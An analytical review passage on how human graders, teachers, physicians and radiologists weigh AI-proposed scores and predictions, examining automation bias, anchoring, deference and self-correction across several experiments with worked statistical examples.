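Berger and colleagues found the same tendency in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. When a person and the AI disagreed, the person switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, so people usually kept their own answer either way. The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 decisions, and the reverse was true in about 13. Switching therefore corrected about 7 decisions and spoiled about 3, while about 14 errors remained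 that switching would have corrected. These rates may not apply to scoring, because a grader can move part of the way towards the AI's score, which isn't possible in a yes-or-no choice.

The experts' revisions on correct items were also oddly concentrated, falling on only 19% of the 80 items (about 15), according to the paper. Twelve experts can make at most 180 revisions on 15 items, and they made about 163, so nearly every expert must have revised nearly every one of those items, while nobody revised the other 65. The AI's comments on those items could have been unusually convincing, or the experts could have talked to one another before revising. (The adjudicator drew on a discussion among them, but the paper doesn't say when it took place.) Such uniform revision is harder to reconcile with the report that only eight of the twelve became more accurate. The 19% may refer to something narrower,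 such as items whose average score changed. If the experts did revise as a group, the evidence is about 15 group decisions, which is much weaker than 163 separate ones.

After planted errors, the experts also made about 55 revisions that did not count as misdirection, or about 18% of all their scores on those items. That is close to the 16% for constructive revisions after correct AI scores. If most of the 55 were improvements, the experts improved their scores about as often when the AI score was wrong as when it was right. The AI's written comments might have helped even when the score beside them was wrong. But practice or a second look could also explain any improvement, since no group re-scored the videos without AI. For the same reason, the researchers describe the 0.14-point gain as an association and don't claim that the AI caused it.

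### How much an objection is worth

Dong and colleagues suggest using experts' disagreement with the AI as a signal that an item needs another look. The reliability of that signal depends on how often the AI is wrong. The table below applies the catch rate of 44% and the false-alarm rate of 10% to 1,000 AI scores.

| | 25% of AI scores wrong | 5% of AI scores wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores | 250 | 50 |
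| Objections to wrong scores | 110 | 22 |
| Objections to correct scores | 75 | 95 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 59% | 19% |
| Wrong scores with no objection | 140 | 28 |

The graders are equally good at telling wrong scores from correct ones in both columns, but with a more accurate AI they have fewer errors to catch and more correct scores to object to by mistake. The same result follows from the odds. Graders object to 44% of wrong AI scores and 10% of correct ones, so an objection multiplies the odds of an error by 4.4. If a quarter of the scores are wrong, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4.4:3, and an objection is more likely right than not. If one in twenty is wrong, they rise from 1:19 to 4.4:19, and about four objections in five are mistaken. An objection is equally likely to be right or mistaken when about 18.5% of the AI's scores are wrong.

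The experiment resembles the first column because planted errors made up 26 of the 106 items in the comparison. Without planting, the AI made large errors much less often. Its score was more than a point away from the adjudicated reference on 6 of the 86 unaltered items (7%). At that rate, only about one objection in four would be justified.

Graders' objections can be worth checking even when most of them are wrong. With 5% of AI scores wrong, a second examiner who rechecked the 117 scripts with objections would find 22 errors, compared with about 6 in 117 scripts chosen at random. But an objection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, and another 28 errors would remain among the scripts nobody questioned. If two graders independently objected to the same score, the chance of an error would rise to about half. Real graders share gaps in knowledge, so a second objection will usually raise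 the chance by less.

The table is based on the assumption that graders catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, but research on visual search gives reasons to doubt this. People miss targets far more often when the targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this is also true of trained radiologists and airport screeners. In the mammography study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, when 1% of the cases had cancer, readers missed cancers that were found when half of the cases did.

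Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested whether the same happens with an AI's errors. People recruited online looked for a letter T among similar shapes, while a simulated AI drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified as the T. In one experiment, the AI was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. Sometimes it boxed a shape in an image that contained no T. Participants could catch this error just by looking inside the box, and nearly all did so when the AI was often wrong. The group whose AI was right 95% of the time overlooked significantly more of these errors. A follow-up with accuracies between 70% and 90% showed only a trend in the same direction, so the effect may be small until errors become very rare.

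Judging a teaching video isn't much like searching for a letter, and nobody has repeated the video experiment with fewer planted errors. Still, graders caught 44% of the errors when about a quarter of the items in the analysis had a badly wrong score, and they might catch a smaller share when working with a good AI. They might also raise fewer false alarms. If 5% of AI scores were wrong, and graders caught 30% of the errors and objected to 5% of the other scores, about 24% of their objections would be justified, slightly more than in the table, but they would miss 35 of the 50 errors instead of 28. A better AI can therefore make each objection more likely to be justified even as graders miss a larger share of the errors.

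### The effect of the warning

The experts in the video experiment knew that the AI could be wrong, which may have influenced the results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 university students diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of the 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with the same ratio of dark to light cells. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for students told nothing about its accuracy.

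The clearest difference was between the students who had read about the 20% error rate and those who had read nothing. It appeared in the second half of the AI-assisted trials, as the uninformed students came to follow the AI more. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped.

A school that introduces an AI grader by praising its accuracy may therefore see more misdirection than Dong and colleagues did. Their procedure also required experts to rate each AI score before deciding whether to revise, and a teacher with many scripts to mark may get no such prompt. A warning does not remove the problem either. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, students who had AI support and a warning still made more errors than students who classified the samples without AI.

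## Leaving a wrong score in place: the source of the score and the direction of its error

Unlike the experts in the teaching-video experiment, a grader who sees the AI score from the start has no blind score to keep. If the AI proposes 6 for the fire-and-wine answer, which deserves a 4, the grader has to overrule the AI, and may leave the score at 6 or lower it only to 5. Several mental processes could cause this failure to correct the score fully, and they call for different remedies.

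### Anchoring, automation bias and updating

One possibility is anchoring, in which seeing a number draws the grader's judgement towards it. The clearest demonstrations use numbers that contain no information. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes the best-known one, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The anchors differed by 55 points and the answers by 20, so more than a third of a meaningless difference carried over into the estimates.

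Automation bias concerns the source of a score. A grader with this bias accepts a 6 because a machine produced it, but would have questioned the same 6 from a colleague. Researchers can test for the bias by showing people identical scores and changing only the stated source.

The grader may also be updating, which means treating the AI score as evidence about the right score. Suppose the grader and the AI make independent errors, and neither is too harsh or too generous on average. The most accurate weighted average of their two scores gives the AI score a weight of

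w = s_G² / (s_G² + s_A²),

where s_G and s_A are the standard deviations of the grader's and the AI's errors. If the two are equally accurate, w is 0.5, and a grader whose own impression was 4 should move to 5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large, w is 0.8 and the grader should move to 5.6. Both moves count as misdirection when the right score is 4. Yet a grader who followed this rule on every script would end up closer to the right scores, on average, than one who ignored the AI. Rereading the script would be better still, if there is time.

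A study therefore demonstrates anchoring bias only if it shows that people moved further toward a wrong score than they should have, given how accurate they had reason to think the AI was.

### An experiment on anchoring, and an objection

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this distinction in a formula for yes-or-no decisions. Leaving out their terms for other biases, it comes to

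odds after seeing the AI's answer = odds from one's own reading × (a / (1 − a))^β,

where the odds are those of the answer the AI gives, and a is the AI's accuracy as the person understands it. A person who updates correctly has a β of 1. A β above 1 represents anchoring, because the AI's answer then counts for more than it should.

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 people recruited online predicted whether school students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose fifteen practice cases in which it was. Participants then judged 36 test cases, seeing the AI's prediction before answering each one. The AI was right in only 58% of these cases, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time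 when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25. The researchers measured anchoring by agreement with the AI, and concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from the anchor.

Agreement rises with β, but also with a. Suppose a participant's own reading made a fail three times as likely as a pass, and the participant believed the 85% figure. If the AI predicted a pass, the odds of a pass would be multiplied by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, making them 5.7 to 3 in favour of a pass. The participant would then follow the AI even without anchoring. Had the participant used the AI's true accuracy in the test, the factor would have been only 1.4, and they would have stuck with a fail.

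The effect of time has a similar explanation. If looking longer at the student's record raised the participant's own odds of a fail from 3:1 to 7:1, correct updating would favour overruling the AI even when its stated accuracy was 85%.

Collins makes the objection without algebra. He is reluctant to call people biased for relying on "information designed to deceive". He also points out that we cannot tell how people reached their answers from their disagreement with the AI. They might have started from its prediction and adjusted, or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

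The second experiment had 479 participants and included a group that worked without AI. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, this group was right 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 44% in the groups that saw its predictions. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring. But overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, because people who saw the AI's predictions did better when the predictions were right. To match the group without AI on the wrong predictions, they would have had to ignore a system they had good reason to trust.

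Collins's objection seems right. The experiments show that wrong advice from a trusted AI changes people's answers, but they don't show that people gave it more weight than they should have. He suspects that people more often give such advice too little weight. In data he reanalysed from an older forecasting experiment, some people who had chosen to use a statistical model made its forecasts worse by changing them.

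### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

Testing for automation bias in grading requires showing graders identical scores with different labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran such a test with 1,339 practising teachers across Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

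The researchers randomly varied whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system, and whether four answers were correct or only one. With four correct answers the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. With one correct answer the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark, which would be 3 in either case if the teacher left the 5 in place.

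| | Harsh: proposed 5, fair mark 8 | Lenient: proposed 5, fair mark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Mean gap, colleague's mark | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Mean gap, algorithm's mark | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Adjusted difference | 0.300 | −0.108 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.104 to 0.496 | −0.627 to 0.412 |

In the harsh case, teachers ended up further from the fair mark when they believed that an algorithm, rather than a colleague, had proposed the 5. The difference was 0.300 points after adjusting for county, subject and personal characteristics such as age and experience. This is 22% of the gap for a colleague's mark, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The raw means differ by 0.200 points, or 14%. Both estimates are reasonable, and the raw difference lies well within the confidence interval, but the effect may be smaller than 22%.

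A difference of 0.3 points would result if one teacher in ten left the algorithm's 5 in place but would have corrected a colleague's 5 to an 8. It could equally come from many teachers making slightly smaller corrections.

In the lenient case, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include the 0.300 from the harsh case. The label could therefore have had the same effect on both kinds of error. To compare the two cases directly, Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together. They report a positive and statistically significant interaction, meaning the algorithm label widened the gap more in the harsh case than in the lenient one.

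A rough check is less conclusive. The two adjusted estimates differ by 0.41 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.95 if we treat them as independent. The joint analysis may be more precise, partly because it doesn't assume independence. Still, the evidence that the label affected harsh marks is stronger than the evidence that its effect on lenient marks was smaller.

Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered the trial before it began, in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. The public entry describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and doesn't mention harsh or lenient errors. The adjusted estimates average about 0.1 points across both directions of error, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The main finding therefore depends on separating harsh errors from lenient ones.

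Whether the mark was labelled as a colleague's or an algorithm's, teachers left larger gaps when it was too lenient than when it was too harsh. The difference was 0.55 points for the colleague label and 0.23 for the algorithm label. The paper's summary says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", but this compares the two labels, not lenient marks with harsh ones. Many teachers may simply dislike giving a 2, whatever mark they have seen. In the video experiment, by contrast, experts objected slightly more often to over-praise than to over-criticism, so neither direction is reliably easier to correct.

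### Failing to see an error and declining to correct it

Teachers only had to count the correct answers on a list, so the AI's errors were hard to miss, even though the paper's title is about why experts "miss" them. The researchers never asked whether the proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment didn't measure whether teachers recognised the errors. Some teachers may have skimmed the survey, which typically took seven minutes and earned a charity 50 cents per response, but random assignment should have spread them evenly between the labels.

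The difference between the labels therefore looks like reluctance to override, which is deference in the strict sense. Goulas and colleagues accept this when discussing limitations, writing that the estimates capture "source-based deference". In their conclusion, they nevertheless argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. That would follow if the teachers had failed to see the errors, but they may well have seen them and let them stand. Displaying mistakes more clearly would help teachers who overlook them but would do little for those who hesitate to overrule the system.

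The study also had no group of teachers who graded without a proposed mark, so it can't show how much anchoring occurred. Even without seeing a proposed 5, a strict teacher might give 7 for four correct answers out of five, and a kind one might give 4 for a single correct answer. Some of the average gap of 1.4 to 1.9 points may therefore be unrelated to the proposed mark. The paper states that teachers anchored strongly, citing clusters of marks at the "benchmark grade". But elsewhere it uses "benchmark" for the fair mark, and a cluster there would mean that many teachers had corrected the error completely.

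Without such a group, we also can't tell whether the algorithm label increased deference or the colleague label reduced it. Teachers may suspect a harsh colleague, but not an algorithm, of being in a bad mood or disliking the student. They would then correct the colleague's mark more fully even if they had no special faith in machines.

A follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), could help settle this. The plan was to recruit 1,500 teachers, include a condition with no AI mark, and vary whether the AI's mark was accurate. The registry entry lists no results. Another trial, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), registered in February 2026, varies how strict the AI's recommendations are.

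### Low ratings of the AI and deference to its marks

After entering their own mark, teachers rated the colleague or algorithm that had proposed the 5 on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. They rated the algorithm below the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. These ratings contradict the headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou calls this mismatch between attitudes and behaviour the most surprising result and says that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant."

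The paper nevertheless explains the harsh result by perceived ability. Its mediation analysis multiplies the label's effect on a rating by the association between that rating and the final gap. The product estimates how much of the label's effect on the gap could have come through that perception. In the harsh case it is 0.218 points for ability and 0.143 for responsibility, which the paper gives as 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.300. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. The direct and indirect effects also sum to about 0.34 rather than 0.300, which would make the shares 64% and 42%.

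To reconcile the low ratings with the deference, Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. They support this by noting that the algorithm's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller in the harsh case than in the lenient one. But they also report that teachers rated the algorithm much the same in both cases, while their ratings of the colleague changed. The disadvantage apparently shrank because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague.

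The signs in the analysis are also a problem for the paper's explanation. If teachers rated the algorithm as less able, the product for ability can be positive only if lower ability ratings went with larger gaps. Teachers who thought less of the source would then have corrected its mark less, the reverse of what the paper proposes. The explanation holds only if teachers in the harsh case rated the algorithm as *more* able once the analysis adjusted for their other characteristics, which is hard to reconcile with the averages the paper describes.

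The ratings are also limited as an explanation because teachers gave them after grading. A teacher who had left the 5 in place might have rated its source as competent to justify the decision. The researchers call the analysis suggestive, and the deference to harsh marks is better established than any reason for it.

The mediation results are easier to interpret in the lenient case. Teachers thought less of the algorithm on all five qualities, and those who thought less of the source corrected its mark more, but the label's overall effect was still indistinguishable from zero.

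The effect of the label on harsh marks was 0.463 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.442 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological skills lower. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers advise caution about these differences. The median self-rating for technological skills was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many teachers in the "low" group still considered themselves competent. The effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience, which the section on expertise and training discusses.

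Distrust does seem to make some people more vigilant. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with negative attitudes toward AI changed more of the AI-generated labels they checked. They changed more correct labels but also left fewer wrong ones in place, and were more accurate overall. This is consistent with the Greek result, because it compares people with different attitudes, while the Greek experiment compares two labels. More than half of the people in *Bias in the Loop* skipped the attitude survey, so those who answered may not be typical.

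### An AI prediction and a familiar test of equal accuracy

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) found that an AI label made the same information less persuasive to physicians, which counts against the idea that people generally favour machine advice. In this Danish experiment, 372 primary care physicians estimated the probability that hypothetical patients had a urinary tract infection. They first judged each case from the symptoms and background, then revised their estimate after seeing a positive or negative result. Some saw the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test that they routinely use, while others saw the prediction of a hypothetical AI tool.

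The researchers described both as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of uninfected patients. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should double the odds of infection (0.8/0.4), and a negative one should divide them by three (0.6/0.2). A physician who starts at 50% should therefore go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one. Negative results are more informative, so they should move the estimate further.

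Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result. The average change after an AI result was 7.6 points (41%) smaller. Much of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw AI results changed their estimate by less than three points in most of their six cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. Physicians who used the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they gave its negative results too little weight.

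The estimated responses of all physicians who saw the AI's predictions imply that a physician starting at 50% would move to about 65% after a positive result and 35% after a negative one. Physicians treated the two results as equally informative, a mistake they didn't make with the dipstick. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, which teaches physicians that a negative dipstick is good evidence against infection but offers no such rule for a new AI tool. The error also affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription if the result came from the AI.

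The Danish data give little support to a common pattern in which people accept bad news from an AI, such as a low mark or an infection, more readily than good news. Physicians who feared missing an infection should have shifted their estimates less after a reassuring AI result than after a worrying one, but the shifts were almost equal in log-odds.

The two experiments are compatible because they compare AI with different things. The Greek teachers compared it with a colleague whose accuracy they didn't know and who had just proposed an unfair mark, while the Danish physicians compared it with a trusted test of known accuracy. People may well defer to an AI more than to a harsh colleague and less than to a familiar test. The physicians had also recorded their own estimate first, as graders do when they give a blind score. Because the patients were hypothetical, no result was right or wrong,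 so the physicians' caution can't be counted as catching errors.

Physicians could have had a good reason to give the AI less weight. The AI used the patient's history, including diagnoses and prescriptions, and the case descriptions already contained some of that information. A physician who had considered that information in their first estimate should revise that estimate less after seeing the AI's prediction than after a separate, equally accurate test.

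But a second part of the experiment suggests that physicians rarely reason this way. They saw an AI prediction and a dipstick result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick result. These physicians should have moved their estimates by about 7.3 percentage points less than those who had two independent results, but the two groups moved by almost the same amount. Physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive AI prediction with the positive dipstick result it already included as when they saw an equally accurate AI prediction alone.

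Graders could make the same mistake with scores from two AI systems, which may share a bias. A grader who treats the second score as independent confirmation will be even less inclined to overrule a wrong score.

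## Correcting one's own mistake after accurate AI feedback

An accurate AI score is most useful when the grader's blind score is wrong. Suppose a grader gives the fire-and-wine answer a 2 because they overlook the sentence about expensive wine, and the AI proposes the correct 4. The grader can correct the mistake by noticing the disagreement, accepting that the 2 may be wrong, checking the script and revising the score. Copying the 4 without checking would also correct the score, but a grader who does that would copy a wrong score just as readily.

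### Where self-correction breaks down

Graders can miss a disagreement with the AI if they compare only total scores. For example, if a grader gives the two parts of an answer 1 and 3, and the AI gives them 3 and 1, both totals are 4. A grader who didn't write down a score before seeing the AI's may also forget that their first impression was different.

A grader who does notice the gap between their score and the AI's may attribute it to an AI error, sometimes correctly. Checking the script would settle the matter, but this takes time and knowledge. One expert in the teaching-video experiment, for example, didn't know enough biology to judge the AI's point about DNA replication. Even a grader who finds the overlooked sentence may raise the score only from 2 to 3, as a compromise with the AI's score.

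These losses compound, so a grader who completed each of the four steps 80% of the time would correct only about 41% of the mistakes that an accurate AI score could reveal (0.8⁴).

Graders can correct their own mistakes after seeing AI feedback. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), five experienced teaching assistants commented on economics essays as usual, then compared their comments with an AI's. Two realised that they had overlooked students' mistakes, and two others had overlooked evidence that a student had met a criterion.

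### The pull of a first estimate

Psychologists have found that people tend to give their own first estimate too much weight when they receive advice, a bias called egocentric discounting. In the usual experiment, people estimate a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then see someone else's estimate and give a final answer. On average, they stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice, even when the adviser is likely to be just as accurate. One plausible reason is that people know why they chose their own number but not why the adviser chose theirs.

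How much accuracy a grader loses by discounting advice depends on how good the advice is. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) of a grader's final scores when their blind scores are typically off by 1 point. The errors are assumed to be independent and unbiased, as in the earlier formula for weighting an AI score.

| What the grader does | AI's errors equally large | AI's errors half as large |
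|---|---|---|
| Keeps the blind score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves 30% of the way to the AI score | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Moves by the best fraction | 0.71 (50%) | 0.45 (80%) |
| Copies the AI score | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the AI is as accurate as the grader, a grader who moves only 30% of the way toward the AI's score still gets most of the possible gain in accuracy. If the AI is much more accurate, the same 30% shift leaves the typical error at 0.72 when it could be 0.45. Human graders therefore lose more accuracy through egocentric discounting as AI graders improve.

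People don't always discount advice. The British GPs described earlier moved slightly more than halfway toward a risk calculator's estimate.

### Essay scores before and after AI feedback

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, ran an early experiment on self-correction in grading. They used 50 English essays on one topic by Chinese high-school students, with official scores out of 20 as the reference. Five experienced English teachers and ten novices (trainee teachers with no grading experience) first scored the essays blind. They then saw the AI's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own scores. The AI was a small Llama 3 model from Meta that the researchers had trained to grade essays, and it is well behind current systems.

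| | QWK with the official scores |
|---|---|
| Novices alone | 0.5256 |
| Novices with AI | 0.6609 |
| Experts alone | 0.7117 |
| AI alone | 0.7302 |
| Experts with AI | 0.7734 |

The novices gained a statistically significant 0.135, but they still agreed with the official scores less than the AI did, so they would have done better by copying it. The experts gained 0.062 and ended above the AI, which would count as complementary performance if the result held up, but with only five experts the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

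That p-value matches a test that treats the blind and assisted results as coming from two separate groups of five teachers. The same five teachers produced both, so a paired test, which compares each teacher with themselves, would have suited the design better. It could have given stronger or weaker evidence of a gain, depending on how much the gain varied between teachers.

Xiao and colleagues also conclude that AI feedback raised novices to the level of experts, because the assisted novices did not differ significantly from the unassisted experts. Calculated from the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.15 in the experts' favour to 0.04 in the novices' favour. The original gap was 0.19, so the novices may have closed all of it or only a small part.

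As in the teaching-video experiment, no group took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may come from practice. By the second round, the graders had already read all 50 essays and knew how good the best and worst ones were. Novices presumably had the most to learn from this, so practice alone could also produce a larger gain for them than for experts. The experts reported that the AI made them more efficient, but they were returning to essays they had already read.

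Some of the gain may also have come from graders using the scale better rather than finding mistakes. The researchers had trained the AI on scored essays from the same collection, so graders could see from its scores how generous the official markers were. A novice who had scored every essay three points too low could raise their QWK just by adding three points to each. Their scoring would improve, but they wouldn't have found anything they had overlooked in an essay. Xiao and colleagues report average QWKs rather than individual revisions, and acknowledge that further experiments are needed to show when AI feedback helps graders correct errors and when it misleads them.

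A random control group would solve the practice problem. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes such a design for written peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. An AI commented on a random selection of reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them, and the reviewers could then revise them. Comparing these reviews with those that received no comments separates the AI's effect from ordinary second thoughts. A grading experiment could do the same by giving AI scores to a random half of the graders and asking the other half only to look again.

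The exam study described at the start, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, shows why a second look matters. On twenty of the papers, the instructor's blind grades and the AI's differed by half a mark or more on 116 of 440 question parts. This comparison prompted a recheck, in which the instructor raised eight grades, all on three papers, to match the AI's. The instructor also changed three other grades, for a drawing in which the student had put the correct shape in the wrong plane, but based these changes on the student's work, independently of the AI's grades.

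The instructor also overrode seven of the AI's grades, for example where it had given credit for keywords without understanding. Most of the 116 disagreements remained, which may reflect real differences of judgement or reluctance to change a first score. The instructor was also the paper's author and the only human grader, so nobody else checked which explanation was right.

### Teaching assistants and the AI's judgements

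After the sessions with the five teaching assistants, Lu and colleagues built a grading tool called FeedbackWriter. It divides essay grading into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the student explains that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. For each criterion, the AI highlights relevant sentences, judges whether the student met the criterion and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can reverse the judgement with a click, and the box for the final comment starts empty.

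The researchers tested FeedbackWriter in a University of Michigan economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. They randomly assigned the assistants and their classes to use either FeedbackWriter or a version without AI for the first essay assignment, then swapped the groups for the second. Students' final drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher after revision when their assistant had used the AI, an effect of half a standard deviation, but the students did no better on a later test of the material. An AI scorer, not the assistants, measured the quality of the drafts.

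According to the tool's logs, the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and changed 11.3%. Michigan Engineering's press release about the trial, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, gives these figures as 88% and 12% and describes the changes as corrections, but the logs alone don't show whether the assistants or the AI were right. The exact rate of change is also uncertain. The 11.3% is based on 2,747 changes, but the paper also reports an average of 2.83 changes per essay, which over 703 essays comes to about 2,000 changes, or 8%.

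The assistants changed four or five judgements per essay on the first assignment but fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria in the second assignment. That seems likely, because a different group of assistants used the AI for each assignment, so the drop can't have come from the same people growing careless. But the two groups may have differed in how readily they overruled the AI.

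An expert also judged 60 of the essays on 35 criteria each, and the AI agreed with the expert 84.6% of the time. By that standard, about 15 of every 100 AI judgements were wrong, and the assistants changed about 11. Even if every change corrected an error, about 4 errors per 100 judgements would have remained, more than a quarter of the total. This is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different samples of judgements and the expert can also be wrong.

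In interviews, the assistants said they formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's. They found the AI stricter than they were and preferred it that way. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." An over-strict judgement prompts the assistant to reread the essay, where a single good passage can refute it. If the AI wrongly accepts a weak explanation, the assistant has less reason to look again.

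The AI's strictness could also help assistants correct themselves. Several said the AI had caught student mistakes they had missed. Assistants working without AI said they realised when grading the final draft that they had missed mistakes in the first draft. The graders in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* also found the AI good at catching small errors they might have overlooked.

This result and the Greek experiment's can both be true. In the Greek experiment, teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when the marks came from an algorithm than when they came from a colleague. The Michigan trial had no judgements from a colleague, so the assistants could have overruled most of the AI's harsh judgements and still have been more likely to overrule a colleague's.

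The assistants also had more reason to take care. They had trained for the job and were grading their own students, who could ask for a regrade, whereas the Greek teachers were answering a short survey about a student they would never meet. FeedbackWriter's highlighted sentences probably made checking easier too, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers also had an easy check and only needed to count correct answers on a list.

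The assistants may also have been less successful than they believed. They told interviewers that harsh judgements were easy to correct, but they couldn't report wrong judgements they had failed to notice, and the published figures don't separate changes to harsh judgements from changes to lenient ones.

### What acceptance rates leave out

*PyEvalAI* (Wandel, Stotko and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower acceptance rate in a smaller study at the University of Bonn, where an AI system graded mathematical and programming exercises. Twenty volunteers submitted 277 solutions to practice tasks, and tutors checked the AI's scores and comments. The tutors kept the AI's score for 65.7% of the solutions, and both the score and the comment for 57.8%. The AI's scores were almost unbiased on average, but their differences from the tutors' scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.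 The AI was sometimes too lenient, for example when it gave full marks for a correct result without the required working.

The gap between 88.7% and 65.7% could arise because the assistants in Michigan judged one criterion at a time, while the tutors in Bonn judged whole solutions. If a score depended on three or four separate yes-or-no judgements, and a grader kept each with a probability of 88.7%, the whole score would stay unchanged between 62% and 70% of the time, a range that includes the Bonn figure. The gap therefore doesn't show that the Bonn tutors were more vigilant or that their AI was worse. Wandel and colleagues also didn't measure how often two tutors would have disagreed, so some of the changes may reflect a tutor's personal standards.

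An acceptance rate does not measure how accurate the final scores are. Suppose an AI is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no judgements, and two graders each accept 89 of them and change 11. If the first grader changes only wrong judgements and the second changes only correct ones, the first will end up with 96 right and the second with 74.

Self-correction is even harder to detect in such data, because the logs contain no blind scores. A grader who keeps an AI score may have agreed with it from the start, discovered a mistake of their own, given up a correct score, or never looked at the work. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the blind score, the AI score, the final score and a reference score for each piece of work.

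### Two errors in combining evidence

A large radiology experiment comes closer to this standard. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They used the majority view of five experienced chest specialists as the reference.

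The researchers also addressed the effect of practice. One group of radiologists read each case first without AI and then with it, as the essay graders did. Another group read every case with and without AI in varying order, at least two weeks apart. The rest, who were the majority, saw each case only once. The order made no detectable difference to accuracy, though radiologists became faster as they gained experience with the software. Practice may matter more for novice essay graders, since the radiologists already read X-rays for a living.

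The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved when the radiologists had been unsure, and fell when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Many of those confident readings were presumably already right, which left more room to introduce errors than to correct them.

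To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. In the model that fitted best,

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI factor)^0.26.

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction would multiply the odds if it were independent of the radiologist's reading. Someone who combined two independent readings correctly would have exponents of 1. The exponent of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. The researchers call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. The model also fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

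Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 40% chance of the abnormality, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI then predicts 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, which are about 3.9 times the starting odds.

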